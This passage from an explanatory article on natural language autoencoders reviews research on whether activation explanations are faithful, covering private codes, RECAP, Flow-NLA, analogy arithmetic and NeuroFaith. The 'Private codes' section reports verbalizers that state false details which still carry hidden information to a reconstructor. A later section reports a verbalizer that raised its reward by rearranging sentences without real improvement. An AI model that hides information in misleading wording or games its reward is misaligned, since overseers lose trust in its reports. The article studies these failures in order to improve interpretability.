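| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Hide words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide the words that carry content | 0.04 |

The score stays high after rewording but drops when the subject matter is lost, so Dingeto concludes that the score mostly reflects the gist of the text. Many specific facts were also hard to find in the activation itself. After correcting for chance, simple classifiers recovered specific facts from single activations about 6% of the time, compared with 18% for the gist. If a verbalizer states a detail that the activation does not contain, it is guessing, and the activation has no information against which the reconstructor could check the guess.

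### Private codes

Dingeto also built a setting in which the true content of every activation was known. A small transformer learned to continue stories made from a template with five slots. The name, place and object came before the point where Dingeto read the activation, while the activity and the ending came after it. An NLA trained on these activations gave one explanation with a score of 0.94 that was almost entirely wrong:

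| Slot | Explanation | Story | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | market | forest | 0.10 |
| Object | mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| Activity | paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| Ending | shell | bead | 0.00 |

Three false claims affect the score, while the one true claim hardly does. The activation could not have contained the activity, because the story had not reached it yet, so the verbalizer's choice of "paint" must give the reconstructor some other information about the activation. Dingeto calls such wording a private code. Private codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. For the slots involved, the share of claims that were grounded exceeded the share that were true by 0.30 to 0.80.

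Dingeto exposed the codes with an independent reconstructor, trained without any of the verbalizer's outputs so that it could not learn their conventions. For slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop did not occur simply because the new reconstructor was worse. In the two-state example, a reconstructor that decoded "comply" in its ordinary sense would return −1 for every +1, which would reveal the swap immediately.

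It is less clear whether large NLAs use private codes. In early experiments without a warm start, the text from some of Anthropic's NLAs became garbled while their FVE rose. With the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. When Denamganaï had an uninvolved model rewrite explanations, the reconstruction moved only 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction from another activation's explanation.

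These results are evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. They are weaker evidence against a code in which "market" stands for a forest, because a French translation would still mention a market and the reconstructor might still decode it as a forest. Replacing the reconstructor is a better test for that kind of code.

### Changing the reward or the model

As a remedy, Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the released NLA's verbalizer for grounded claims. Both raised the reward, but the separate audit of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences.

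Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different reward in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They point out that a reconstructor that must give a single answer does best by returning the average of the activations a text might describe. Suppose one text fits activations of −1 and +1 equally often, while another fits 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or +2 with equal chance. In both cases the best answer is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so the two texts get the same score under the usual measure. Their method, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation. In three model families, it kept the gains in usefulness from ordinary training while slowing the growth in false claims.

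Dingeto's own proposal is to change the model under study so that its activations contain the facts a report should state. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to the model during training. They read an activation and predict content that the researcher has chosen, such as the object in a story. The model and the classifiers together minimise

loss on predicting the next word + w × loss on predicting the chosen content,

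where w sets the importance of the second task. The researcher knows the correct answers from the text, so neither a verbalizer nor a reconstructor has to supply them.

With the template stories, new classifiers could then read all the chosen content from the activations, and the model's ability to predict text barely changed. New NLAs trained on these models stated this content correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared in any of the five main runs.

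The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. A newly trained verbalizer's statements about which words had appeared were true 44 to 46% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. A classifier that read the activation ranked a true claim from the verbalizer above a false one 96.5% of the time, up from 82.3%. So for this model, checking the activation directly is more reliable than reading the verbalizer's text.

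RECAP also changes the model being explained, so an accurate explanation of the trained model is not evidence about the original. Developers cannot add the method to a finished model without training it further. When Dingeto continued training Pythia without the extra classifiers, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps. The method covers only content that someone has chosen in advance, so it does not help with concepts that people have not yet named. Information can also be readable without the model using it. Altering the activation that held the chosen content barely changed the model's behaviour.

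### Does composition survive translation?

Explanations might preserve how activations combine even if their individual claims are unreliable. Researchers cannot test for a full homomorphism, because English has no operation for adding and subtracting paragraphs, but they can check whether the explanation of a combined activation names the expected result.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used word analogies, such as man is to king as woman is to queen. They recorded an activation for each word, computed

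king − man + woman,

and gave the result to a verbalizer that had been trained only on single, unaltered activations. They did this for 30,176 combinations in four open models and counted how often the explanation named each word.

| Word | Explanations that named it |
|---|---|
| Target ("queen") | 80–87% |
| Added word from the second pair ("woman") | 45–78% |
| Added word from the first pair ("king") | 27–34% |
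| Subtracted word ("man") | Almost none |

Two controls make it unlikely that the verbalizer simply recognised "king" and "woman" and guessed the rest, which it could have done because the analogies come from a well-known collection. Explanations that mentioned neither of the added words named the target even more often, in 91 to 95% of cases. Among analogies where the activation for "woman" alone never led the verbalizer to mention "queen", the combined activation still produced the target 77 to 82% of the time.

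These figures come from activations at the word itself, and the arithmetic carries over into the explanations only at some positions. At the next position, the target appeared in 54% of explanations for Qwen2.5-7B, and one position later no model's explanations named any of the words. At the final position before the answer, the effect returned clearly only in the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B.

The experiment shows that the verbalizer follows additions and subtractions well enough to name the result, but it does not test whether the rest of the explanation is true. It also suggests that a tool that normally describes one activation at a time could be used to report relations between activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted a model's activations from those of a fine-tuned copy with a secret word, and the verbalizer's description of the difference included the word for most of the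 copies they tested.

An evaluator could likewise ask the verbalizer to describe the difference between C and D in the four-item example. The verbalizer would receive only the direction of that difference, because the researchers rescale every vector to the same length. The description might therefore capture how C and D differ, but not whether B is closer to C than to D.

### Checking the concepts that an explanation names

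Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, do not try to regenerate the activation. Their method starts from a model's explanation of its own answer, extracts the concepts it names, and checks each one against the model's internals. The score is

(named concepts that pass the check) ÷ (all named concepts).

One test uses questions with an intermediate step, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The answer is Sweden, and a good explanation should mention Ingmar Bergman. Another language model extracts the name from the explanation. Patchscopes, which translates activations into text without special training, then checks whether that name appears in the early processing of the question. When the four models answered correctly, 48 to 69% of their explanations passed.

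A failure can have several causes. The models' internals appeared to contain the correct intermediate name for only 48 to 65% of the questions the models answered correctly. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes connect the film directly to the country. Patchscopes may also have missed the name, since Li and colleagues found that it often gave wrong answers about activations. The name counts as present if it is found in any of the activations searched, so searching more activations makes the check easier to pass. However, Bhan and colleagues found that the size of the search changed the scores by only about 10%.

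For classification tasks, they used a stricter check that tests whether a concept affects the answer, whereas finding Bergman's name shows only that the name is present. They found a direction for each concept, removed it from the activations, and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. Between 53% and 96% of the concepts in explanations of correct answers passed, depending on the model and the task.

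NeuroFaith would catch some errors that reconstruction misses. In the story about Mia, a reliable check would find no mirror in the activation, even though the word helped the reconstructor. Dingeto tried a similar check on the standard story models. Every claim it flagged was false, but it flagged only 27 of 733 false claims because the classifiers could rarely identify the true content with confidence.

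The score also doesn't penalize omissions, so an explanation that names one correct concept gets full marks. Nor does it measure how the concepts are related. An explanation that the model first thought of Sweden and then worked back to Bergman would name the same director and get the same score as one with the steps in the right order.
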